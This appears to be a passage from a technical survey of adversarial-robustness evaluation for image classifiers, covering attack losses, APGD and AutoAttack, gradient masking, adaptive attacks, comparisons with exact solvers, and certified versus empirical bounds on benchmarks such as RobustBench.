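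Cross-entropy can also leave the attack without a gradient, because its gradient depends on how far the correct class's probability is from 1. If there are two classes and the correct one's score is 200 higher, the other's probability is about 10<sup>−87</sup>, which single precision rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero and PGD doesn't move. Dividing both scores by 100 leaves every predicted label unchanged, but lowers the correct class's probability to about 88% and restores a usable gradient.

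Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence by Matan Atzmon and colleagues. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and dividing the scores by a constant made PGD far more effective.

Carlini and Wagner's loss is the negative of the margin, so it doesn't flatten out when the classifier is confident, but it scales with the scores. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and call the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For scores of 4, 3 and 1 with the first class correct, DLR is −(4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = −1/3, and it stays −1/3 if all three scores are multiplied by 100.

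On 43 networks, Croce and Hein's version of PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with Carlini and Wagner's loss and 48.5% with DLR. The last two usually gave similar results, but on one network Carlini and Wagner's loss left accuracy 21 points higher than DLR did.

Liu and colleagues argue that an attack tends to get stuck if it directly maximises the gap between the strongest wrong class and the correct one. Their attack first lowers the correct class's probability. It then uses a series of losses, each suppressing one of the weaker classes so that more probability goes to the strongest wrong class.

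### Step sizes, target classes and restarts

A fixed step can jump over an error. In the earlier three-ReLU example, the network is wrong between 0.575 and 0.625. From 0.56, a step of 0.1 lands at 0.66, where the margin is flat and the search stops. A step of 0.02 would land at 0.58, inside that interval. With very small steps, however, the search may settle at the nearest local maximum before exploring much of the neighbourhood.

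Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a step size of twice epsilon and halves it when progress slows. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since that check and the step size wasn't halved then. After halving, it returns to the best point found so far. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous move, which smooths the path.

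With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of the 43 networks. APGD wouldn't help in the one-input example because, starting from d = 0, it also moves to −1 and stays there.

An attack can also miss an adversarial example if it always tries to raise the score of the wrong class that currently scores highest. That class may not overtake the correct one anywhere in the neighbourhood, while a lower-scoring class could. A targeted attack picks one wrong class and tries to raise its score above the correct class's. Croce and Hein ran a targeted attack for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, this gave lower accuracy under attack than untargeted APGD with five restarts in 35 of 36 cases, by 12.5 points on one network. On CIFAR-100, it still leaves 90 wrong classes untargeted.

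Restarts address bad starting points, but each one takes as much computation as the first run. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (2025) instead perturbs the current point during projected gradient ascent (usually called projected gradient descent, or PGD, in work on attacks) so that the search can leave a point where it would otherwise stop.

### Searching for the nearest error

Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the minimum adversarial distance. It minimises the squared L2 length of the change plus a constant c times the margin, counting the margin only while it is positive. It computes each pixel from a new variable, using a function whose values always lie between 0 and 1, so the search never produces an invalid image.

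The result depends on c. Suppose the margin is 0.3 − 2t after a change of size t, so the attack minimises t² + c × max(0.3 − 2t, 0). If c is 0.1, it stops at t = 0.1, where the margin is 0.1. If c is 0.15 or more, it stops at t = 0.15, on the boundary. Carlini and Wagner therefore run the attack repeatedly and use binary search to find the smallest c that works.

DeepFool, another minimum-distance attack, needs no such constant. At each step it treats the network as linear, calculates how far away the boundary with each wrong class would be, and moves to the closest. In the one-input example, the margin at d = 0 is 1 and the slope is 0.5, so DeepFool's linear estimate puts the boundary at d = −2. If the attacker may move d beyond −1, DeepFool finds an error at −2 and reports a distance of 2. But the nearest error is at about d = 0.86, so with an epsilon of 1, DeepFool's answer would make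 the sample look safe.

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) resembles DeepFool but keeps pulling the search back towards the original sample, so it finds misclassified points closer to that sample. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) describes the many interchangeable parts that attacks like these share, such as the loss, the random start and the rule for taking steps, and recombines them into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. The best attack depended heavily on the data, the attacker's limits and whether the network had been trained to resist attacks.

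### AutoAttack and Square Attack

Since no single attack is best everywhere, Croce and Hein combined four into AutoAttack, which has no settings for the user to tune:

| Attack | Runs per sample | Steps or queries per run |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 1 | 100 |
| APGD on a targeted form of DLR | 9 | 100 |
| Targeted FAB | 9 | 100 |
| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 |

A sample counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds. If all four fail, they have checked about 6,900 points in the sample's neighbourhood.

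Square Attack uses only the network's scores, not its gradients. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels, keeps the change if the loss improves, and tries another square. Under L-infinity it moves pixels to their limits, so it can jump across regions where the gradient points the wrong way. In the ten-input example, a similar search that sets one random input at a time to −1 or 1 would usually find the error within a hundred queries, whereas PGD would need about a million restarts.

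The table gives accuracy under each attack for five of the networks Croce and Hein tested. Two are by Mądry et al., and the other three are CIFAR-10 defences by Atzmon et al., Tianyu Pang et al. and Chang Xiao et al.

| Network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
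| Mądry, MNIST | 98.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| Atzmon | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Pang | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Xiao | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

FAB found no adversarial examples on Xiao's network, and an attack using only the cross-entropy loss would have made Pang's look almost immune. On Mądry's MNIST network, Square Attack did better than any of the gradient attacks. A network that resists gradient attacks can therefore still be vulnerable to other attacks. This doesn't contradict the conjecture about first-order attacks, because Square Attack isn't one.

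AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 networks from published defences. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 steps. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test rather than a definitive one.

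Some evaluators run less than the minimum. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits the FAB attack, cuts the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40 and tests only a quarter of the images. It estimates that the resulting accuracies are about half a point higher than those on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack.

### Gradient masking

In gradient masking, a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. For example, a defender might round every input to the nearest 0.1 before passing it to the linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5). Tiny changes to the input then usually have no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never moves. But the worst point for the sample (0.3, 0.4, 0.2) is still (0.2, 0.5, 0.1), with a score of −0.05, because rounding doesn't change that point.

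Han and Rubinstein described a similar effect in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (2017). They studied support vector machines that score an input by its similarity to training examples, where similarity falls with distance r as exp(−γr²). At a distance of 0.1, the similarity is 0.37 if γ is 100, but about 10<sup>−44</sup> if γ is 10,000. On a small dataset, both settings gave perfect test accuracy, but with the larger γ the gradient nearly vanished between the classes, and attacks slowed down or moved away from the boundary. They proposed choosing γ to make these attacks fail as a defence, but the errors may remain even when gradient descent doesn't find them.

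Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were said to resist attackers with full knowledge but had no certificates. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, while staying within each defence's own limits on the attacker. Of the other two, Mądry and colleagues' training on PGD attacks held up best, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

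They used a different method for each of three causes:

- **The defence has no usable derivative**, as with rounding. The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but computes the gradient as if the troublesome step were a smooth one that behaves similarly. In the rounding example, treating the rounding as if it did nothing recovers the weights and finds the worst point in one step.
- **The defence is random**, for instance because it shifts or resizes each image at random. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation. By averaging 20 gradients per step, Croce and Hein reduced the accuracy of one randomised classifier from a reported 40.8% to 18.2%.
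- **The defence runs a long calculation on the input first**, such as repeatedly adjusting it towards a typical image, and the gradient vanishes or explodes on the way back. The attacker searches only among inputs that this calculation would leave unchanged, so the gradient no longer has to pass through it.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an evaluation may have run into masked gradients:

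- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without gradients does better than one with them.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some samples.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger epsilon doesn't lead to more errors.

They warn that the list may not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had nevertheless begun to treat it as conclusive, especially for defences that add random noise to the network. The ten-input network shows why that is risky. PGD does better than a single step, it succeeds once epsilon is large enough, and a random point has a probability of only about 10<sup>−18</sup> of being an error, so only an attack without gradients would reveal the problem.

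The choice of gradient-free attack matters too. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, which estimates the slope from the network's outputs at nearby points. SPSA was weaker than PGD on most models, which the paper takes as confirmation that those models' gradients weren't masked. The comparison exposed masking in one type of model. But SPSA still follows the local slope, so in the one-input example it would go from 0 to −1, just as PGD does. SPSA's weaker results are therefore poor evidence that no better point exists elsewhere.

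### Adapting the attack to the defence

Even AutoAttack always runs the same four attacks, so a defence can happen to block them all. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for evaluating defences. According to the summary in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), researchers should adapt their attacks to the defence, use several kinds of attack and verify that each has converged. Florian Tramèr and colleagues later broke thirteen more defences. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) takes from their work the rule that an evaluation must assume the attacker knows how the defence works and can change strategy in response.

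An adaptive attack may still be too weak, and its failure looks the same as genuine robustness. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed testing the attack on a network that is known to have errors:

1. Take one sample and draw random points, some well inside its neighbourhood and some on the edge.
2. Keep the whole network except its last layer, and train a new last layer to give the inner points one label and the edge points another.
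3. Check that it labels all of these points correctly. Every edge point is then an adversarial example for the sample.
4. Run the original attack on the new network and record whether it finds an error.

The attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the samples. Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven of the evaluations failed.

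One defence had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but the attack used to evaluate it found the planted errors for only 4% of samples. The evaluation code let part of the network keep changing during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted error and reduced the defence's accuracy to 1% or less. Another defence tried to detect altered images, but its evaluation used an attack that ignored the detector. An attack on both the classifier and the detector reduced its robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

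The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. In one, the attack worked, but the researchers had given it the network's predicted labels instead of the true ones, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. In the other, the planted errors were so easy to find that random sampling succeeded more than 75% of the time. Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient, since the errors in the real network may be harder to find than the planted ones.

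Defences against query attacks raise the same difficulty. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defence that alters the scores it returns so that an attacker who estimates a direction from them goes the wrong way. Averaging many queries removes random noise but not a consistent bias like this. The defence was tested against two adaptive attacks, one based on averaging and one that tries to learn the defence's pattern, and it did better than two earlier defences against the stronger attack. This is a reasonable start, but it doesn't show how well an attack designed specifically around the bias would do.

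### Choosing attacks by their results

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that AutoAttack doesn't show how close it comes to the worst case or let users trade accuracy for less computation. They run a large pool of minimum-distance attacks and record, for each sample, the smallest distance at which any of them causes an error. If one attack causes errors at distances of 0.3 and 0.5 for two samples and another causes them at 0.4 and 0.2, the combined result is 0.3 and 0.2. They call the resulting curve of accuracy against epsilon the attack frontier.

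Running the whole pool takes too long for routine use, so they build smaller sets of attacks for a given number of queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the network as one query. At each stage, they give more queries to the attack that moves the set furthest toward the frontier per added query. An attack that reproduces the frontier exactly scores 1. The score measures optimality only relative to the pool, since all the attacks may have missed the same closer error.

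Scionis and colleagues tested their sets of attacks on 13 defences they hadn't used to choose the attacks. Under L2, a set with 4,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of them, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries. Under L1, 4,000 queries were enough for 8 defences and 12,000 for all 13. Under L-infinity, the distance for which most of these defences report their results, the sets matched or beat AutoAttack on at most 10.

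## How far approximate attacks fall short of the optimum

Measuring how far a heuristic attack falls short requires the true optimum, which only an exact solver can supply, so direct comparisons use small networks. On these, the better single attacks typically overestimate the minimum adversarial distance by about 10% to 20%, and a pool of several attacks by 2% to 5%. But at a fixed epsilon, an attack can miss a much larger percentage of errors.

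### The Carlini-Wagner attack against proven optima

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) started with ten MNIST images. For each one, they searched for the nearest image that a network gave each of the nine wrong labels, which made 90 cases. The network had about 20,000 weights and 24 ReLUs in each hidden layer, and they also used a second version trained on PGD attacks. In each case they first ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, then used the solver Reluplex and binary search to find the true minimum distance to within 0.001.

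The solver often ran out of time. The table covers only the cases it finished:

| Network | Distance | Cases solved | Mean distance, attack | Mean distance, optimum | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Standard training | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Trained on PGD | L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
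| Trained on PGD | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column is the mean of the gaps for individual cases, so it differs from the gap between the two means. Six solved cases are too few to say much about L1 on the first network.

The solved cases aren't typical of all 90. On the first network under L-infinity, the attack's mean distance was 0.042 in the solved cases and 0.063 overall, so it must have been about 0.078 in the unsolved ones. The first row therefore mostly covers cases with a nearby error. The third row is better evidence, because the solver solved nine cases in ten.

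Many individual results were much worse than the averages, with the true optimum 30% or 40% closer than the attack's result. For the digit 9, the optima on the PGD-trained network were between 21% and 47% closer. If the attack did badly for one wrong label, it often did badly for the same image's other wrong labels, so taking the best result over all nine may not help much.

Carlini and colleagues attributed the cases where attacks fell far short of the optimum to local minima. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent started in a direction that led away from the nearest adversarial example. When they first moved the image a small step towards the known optimum, gradient descent then found it. Random first steps didn't help much, so restarts, which also rely on random starting points, may not help much either.

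On one very small network, a gradient attack usually came close to the optimum but sometimes missed it by a lot. The researchers saw this as support for the broader conjecture by Mądry and colleagues that attacks using only gradients can't do much better than PGD, but the evidence fits the narrower claim better.

### UG100 and pools of attacks

Marro and Lombardi made a much larger comparison, under L-infinity only. They used 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images. For each dataset, they trained three network designs in three ways each, for a total of 18 networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. They ran seven attacks on every image and kept the nearest adversarial example that any of them found. Then they ran MIPVerify, the mixed-integer solver by Tjeng and colleagues, for up to two hours per image to find the true minimum distance. This all took about 45,000 core-hours.

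The table shows how far the mean distance from each attack exceeded the true mean, averaged over the nine networks for each dataset:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Brendel-Bethge | 18.5% | 509% |
| One step along the gradient's sign | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Random noise | 414% | 1,207% |
| Best of all seven | 4.1% | 2.2% |

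The seventh attack, PGD without its random start, gave nearly the same figures as PGD.

The pool beats its best member by a wide margin because the attacks fail on different images. Brendel-Bethge, which starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary towards the sample, did very badly by itself on CIFAR-10. But removing it from the MNIST pool raised the pool's overestimate from 4.1% to 6.8%, more than removing any other attack did. Removing both the one-step attack and random noise made no difference.

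Using a variety of attacks mattered more than running them for longer. The figures above come from settings that allowed most of the iterative attacks thousands of steps. With faster settings, mostly 100 or 200 steps, the pool's overestimate was 4.7% on MNIST and 2.0% on CIFAR-10, and the CIFAR-10 result was slightly better than with the slow settings. All the fast attacks together took about eight hours on a single desktop-class machine.

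In Marro and Lombardi's tests, the gap ranged from 0.3% to 8.8% across networks. Training on PGD attacks widened it for all six designs, for example from 4.5% to 8.8% on one MNIST design and from 1.6% to 4.4% on one CIFAR-10 design. Carlini and colleagues had found no such effect. In the 35 cases that their solver finished for both networks, the gap was 12.3% with standard training and 11.2% after training on PGD. Marro and Lombardi tested far more images and networks, so their result deserves more weight. It suggests that attacks are less accurate on PGD-trained networks, which are the ones whose robustness people most want to measure.

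These averages exclude every image for which the solver didn't prove an optimum, which was 12% of the MNIST results and 16% of the CIFAR-10 results. The share was more than 40% for two networks of one CIFAR-10 design. The excluded images may well be harder for attacks too. However, the solver proved an optimum for every image with the smallest CIFAR-10 design, and the pool's overestimates there were 2.1% to 3.1%, so exclusions can't explain the small gap there.

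The choice of networks is a more serious limit. Marro and Lombardi spent about four months looking for designs that were reasonably accurate but that the solver could still handle. The CIFAR-10 networks labelled only 32% to 56% of images correctly. Networks that are easy for a solver might also be easy for an attack, and the data do not rule this out.

A straight line relating the attack's distance to the true distance explained more than 99% of the variation on average, so a researcher could use it to correct the attack's overestimate. Marro and Lombardi also fitted a cautious line meant to lie below the true distance for 99% of images. On held-out images, it did so about 99% of the time for most networks and 96% for the worst. But fitting such a line requires exact distances for the same network, so the correction isn't available for networks too large to solve exactly.

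The public UG100 dataset contains all the adversarial examples from the attacks and the solver. Anyone with a new attack can run it on the same networks and compare its results with proven optima without repeating the 45,000 core-hours of computation.

### Errors that PGD misses at a fixed epsilon

To measure the shortfall, Tjeng and colleagues instead fixed epsilon and compared the number of test images on which PGD found an error with the number on which the solver found one. A range in the table means that the solver ran out of time on some images.

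| Network | Epsilon | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Worst-case error | Attackable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Same design | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Same design | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Same design | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
| MNIST, larger convolutional | 0.3 | 11.16% | 19.70% | 24.12–24.19% | 34% |
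| MNIST, fully connected | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 15–18% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 18–23% |

The last column gives the share of attackable images on which PGD failed. It excludes images that the network misclassifies without an attack, since finding those takes no search. For the first network, an attack can change the classification from right to wrong on 2.49% of the test images, and PGD did so on 2.22%.

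PGD's error figure for the residual network is at most 1.1 percentage points too low. But excluding inputs the network misclassifies without an attack leaves fewer than five points of error, and PGD missed about a fifth of those.

The four rows for the small convolutional design describe four networks, each trained separately to resist changes of the size in its row, so they don't show what happens when epsilon grows on one network. To look into this, Tjeng and colleagues grouped the attackable images by their minimum adversarial distance and ran PGD once on each, from a single random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when the nearest error was close to the image, and failed much more often when the nearest error was only just inside epsilon. At the same distance, PGD tended to do worse on networks trained for a larger epsilon.

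They explain the effect of distance by how much of the neighbourhood is misclassified. If the nearest error is close to the sample, misclassified points usually fill more of the neighbourhood, so more of PGD's possible starting points lead to one. If the nearest error is at the edge, the misclassified part may be tiny.

An exact solver can find fewer errors than an approximate attack if it runs out of time. On the first network in the table, Tjeng and colleagues replaced the commercial solver Gurobi with a free one, GLPK, which timed out on almost 4% of images. GLPK found errors on 3.50% of the test set, compared with 4.11% for PGD. With too little time, an exact method can miss errors just as a heuristic attack can, though it still proves some of the other images safe.

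### Why the two kinds of gap look so different

Suppose an attack overestimates every minimum distance by 10% and epsilon is 0.1. It then finds an error only if the true distance is at most 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091. It misses every image whose nearest error lies between 0.091 and 0.1.

How many images that is depends on where the distances fall. Take two test sets of 100 images, each with 25 attackable images:

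| Nearest errors of the 25 attackable images | Missed | Error found | True worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 | 2 | 23% | 25% |
| 5 below 0.09 and 20 between 0.092 and 0.1 | 20 | 5% | 25% |

The attack is equally accurate in both cases when measured by distance, but in the second case it misses four fifths of the attackable images.

Training for robustness could produce this kind of bunching, because it pushes errors to about epsilon from the samples but does little to push them further. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have as many of its nearest errors as possible just inside epsilon. The network would look robust to PGD but still be vulnerable.

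The studies also tested different attacks. Marro and Lombardi's 2% to 5% comes from the best of seven attacks, most of which search for the smallest distance themselves, whereas Tjeng and colleagues ran only PGD at one epsilon. The studies roughly agree about single attacks. PGD alone overestimated the MNIST distances by 11% in Marro and Lombardi's data, and Carlini and colleagues found an overestimate of 11.6% for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

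The 43% at an epsilon of 0.4 is harder to explain. An overestimate of 11% would explain it only if about 43% of the attackable images had their nearest error between 0.36 and 0.4. That is possible, but the overestimate may also be larger on networks trained for such large changes. Marro and Lombardi trained their MNIST networks for an epsilon of only 0.05, so their results are weak evidence about this case.

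### Using branch and bound as an attack

A solver can find errors that PGD misses even if it runs out of time on some images. On an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 ReLUs, PGD found errors on 11.51% of test images. The solver used by Tjeng and colleagues found them on 14.36%, although it reached its time limit on another 16%.

In 2022 Huan Zhang and colleagues designed BaB-Attack, a branch-and-bound method meant purely as an attack. It searches the on-off patterns of the ReLUs instead of following the gradient through the input space. It computes bounds for many patterns at once on a graphics processor and keeps only those that look most likely to contain an error. It also uses failed attempts by quick gradient attacks, choosing where to search next from the patterns at points that are nearly misclassified. BaB-Attack found adversarial examples for hard images on which the usual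 attacks had failed, and it was faster than a general mixed-integer solver. Because it drops unpromising patterns without proving them safe, it cannot show that an image has no adversarial examples.

### The best of many attacks as a reference

Nobody knows the optimum for larger networks, so researchers compare each attack with the best result from many attacks. Sheatsley and colleagues call their version the Pareto Ensemble Attack. They plot accuracy against the allowed size of change for each of their 576 attacks, and the ensemble's curve shows the lowest accuracy that any attack reaches at each size. The area between an attack's curve and the ensemble's measures how far the attack falls short.

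None of the 576 attacks matched the ensemble's curve, so none was best throughout. The budget can include computing time as well as the size of the change, so an attack that finds slightly smaller changes but takes far longer scores worse.

They use the whole curve because a single point on it can mislead. On MNIST, they also ranked attacks by the change needed to push accuracy below 1%. Under L-infinity, the best attack needed a change of 0.22, while PGD needed 0.29 and ranked 49th out of 192. Under L2, one of the new combinations needed half as much change as the Carlini-Wagner attack. DeepFool and FAB counted as failures because they never pushed accuracy below 1%, even though they reduced it to a low level with much smaller changes than most attacks.

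The ensemble uses one attack on all images at each size of change, which makes it weaker than choosing the best attack for each image. If one attack fools only images 1 and 2 and another fools only image 3, the ensemble counts two errors, but choosing per image would give three.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. The reference for each image is the smallest distance that any of the attacks found, as in the attack frontier of Scionis and colleagues.

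Their optimality score compares areas under the curve of accuracy against epsilon:

score = (B − area for the attack) / (B − area for the reference)

B is the network's ordinary accuracy multiplied by the epsilon at which the reference reduces accuracy to zero. Suppose a network labels two images correctly and the smallest known distances to an error are 0.2 and 0.4. B is 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, and the area for the reference is the average distance, 0.3. An attack that finds errors at distances 0.25 and 0.4 has an area of 0.325, so it scores (0.4 − 0.325)/(0.4 − 0.3) = 75%.

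The score for a given miss depends on the other images' distances, so it isn't a percentage of distance. If the second image's distance were 1 instead of 0.4, the same miss on the first image would give a score of 94%. A few very robust images can therefore make every attack look better.

On CIFAR-10, the highest average scores were 98.4% under L0, 93.2% under L1, 92.9% under L2 and 97.6% under L-infinity, each from a different attack. The top scores on ImageNet were higher under L0, L1 and L-infinity (99.2% under L-infinity). But the ImageNet reference combined at most ten implementations per distance, compared with up to 42 on CIFAR-10, and a reference made from fewer attacks is easier to match.

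Differences between implementations were sometimes larger than differences between attacks. Under L-infinity on ImageNet, APGD scored 97.0% in one software library, which used the DLR loss by default, and 39.1% in its original code, which used cross-entropy. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, the original code scored 90.9% and another library's version about 26%. That version made five random starts instead of one, so it used up its passes before it could try smaller distances. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that made some attacks crash. An evaluation that names the attack but not the implementation may therefore omit the factor that most affected the result.

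Such a reference is still only an upper bound on the true minimum distance. All 20 attacks in AttackBench use gradients, so a region where the gradient points the wrong way can mislead many of them at once. Marro and Lombardi's pool of seven attacks would score 100% on every network if measured against itself, yet its distances were up to 8.8% too large. Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge this limit and define optimality relative to the attacks they considered.

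### More errors found in a smaller neighbourhood

Researchers can sometimes prove without a solver that an attack has fallen short. A neighbourhood that contains another must have at least as many errors, so an attack that finds more errors in the smaller neighbourhood must have missed some in the larger one.

This happened in Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, a study from October 2026. They ran APGD on 700 ImageNet images that an ordinary ResNet-50 network labelled correctly, with an L1 limit of 20. Under this limit alone, the attack can spend its whole allowance on 20 input values by changing each from 0 to 1. They then added a cap of 64/255 on the change to any one value, which forces the attack to spread the same total over at least 80 values. Each run had 100 steps, and they repeated it up to five times from independent random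 seeds:

| Runs per image | Success without the cap | Success with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.71% | 92.71% |
| 5 | 92.43% | 94.43% |

One run with the cap succeeded on more images than five runs without it. Every change the capped attack found was also allowed without the cap, so at least 94.43% of the images could be attacked successfully under the L1 limit alone. The five runs without the cap therefore fell at least two percentage points short of the optimum.

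Shirian and colleagues ran the attack several times on each image and kept the result with the highest loss. A failed attack can have a higher loss than a successful one, so this choice may have added slightly to the shortfall. They attribute the pattern to limited computation, since the cap changes the shape of the region the search moves through. More runs narrowed the difference from four points to two, which fits that explanation.

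The shortfall was much larger on a vision transformer. On 800 images that it labelled correctly, a single APGD run succeeded on 63.50% without the cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Anyone relying on the uncapped run alone could have concluded that 36.5% of these images were robust, when at most 21.25% could be. A different attack, FMN, reached 76.00% without any cap, so part of the problem was specific to APGD. The capped APGD run found no adversarial example for 170 images, and the experiment can't show how many of them are robust.

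## What an approximate search means for robustness claims and training

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the attack may have missed errors. Certificates give a lower bound, because a verifier can run out of time on an image that is robust.

### The range for one network

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measured both ends of this range for CIFAR-10 networks, using AutoAttack for the upper end and alpha-beta-CROWN for the lower. For each epsilon, they trained a "teacher" on PGD attacks and then a "student" of the same design, using a method that makes certificates easier to obtain:

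| Epsilon | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The student misclassified 2,079 of the 10,000 test images without any attack, and AutoAttack at 2/255 caused errors on another 1,082. The verifier proved 6,508 robust at the same radius, which leaves 331 undecided. Robust accuracy is 65.08% if all 331 have an adversarial example and 68.39% if none do.

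The teacher's range is far wider. The verifier ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten images and certified none of them. With so small a sample, the share it could certify might be as high as a quarter. Even so, these figures don't show whether the teacher or the student is more robust.

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, the two ends of the range, can also rank networks in opposite orders. In a separate comparison at 2/255, the student method had 65.20% certified accuracy and 68.38% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a rival method, CC-DIST, had 59.80% and 69.97%. These ranges overlap, so either network could be the more robust one.

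A stronger attack lowers the upper end of the range for robust accuracy. Tighter bounds or more splits raise the lower end, and a complete verifier also lowers the upper end whenever it finds an error. Giving the verifier more time may not help much. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, cut the verifier's limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds per image to 100, and their comparison of training methods came out the same. Training a network to be easy to verify narrows the range much more, but it produces a different network with a different robust accuracy.

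### The RobustBench leaderboard in 2026

The top entry on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is the 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 93.68% ordinary accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked it first in June 2026.

The 73.71% is only an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy, and RobustBench lists no certificates for this model. A small network from 2020 is one of the few entries with a known lower bound. Its robust accuracy lies in a narrow range, between 32.24% and 32.64%, but it labels only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly.

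RobustBench also records the best known figure for each model, which is lower than AutoAttack's if another attack has found more errors. Three entries show how much this can matter. Each adds a component to a network that was already on the leaderboard:

| Addition | Original network, best known | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top entry | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
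| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, on a 2021 network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Under AutoAttack, all three additions seemed to make the network more robust, but attacks adapted to the additions left every modified network less robust than the original. The attack on MeanSparse replaced a step that blocks gradients with a smooth one, and the attack on the neural ODE block reused adversarial examples computed on the original network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calls MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model because of its 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, although its accuracy under the strongest known attack puts it behind the top entry.

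RobustBench normally excludes defences that behave randomly or run an optimisation loop on each input, because these can make gradient attacks unreliable. This is a reason to be cautious about *DIGN* (2026), a noise-based method for strengthening existing models, which reports 76.11% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. A larger version's accuracy fell from 82.09% without an attack to 75.68% with one, a loss of about 6 points, while the leaderboard's top entry loses 20. The small loss could reflect real progress or masked gradients, and an attack designed around the noise could show which.

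### Training on the worst point found

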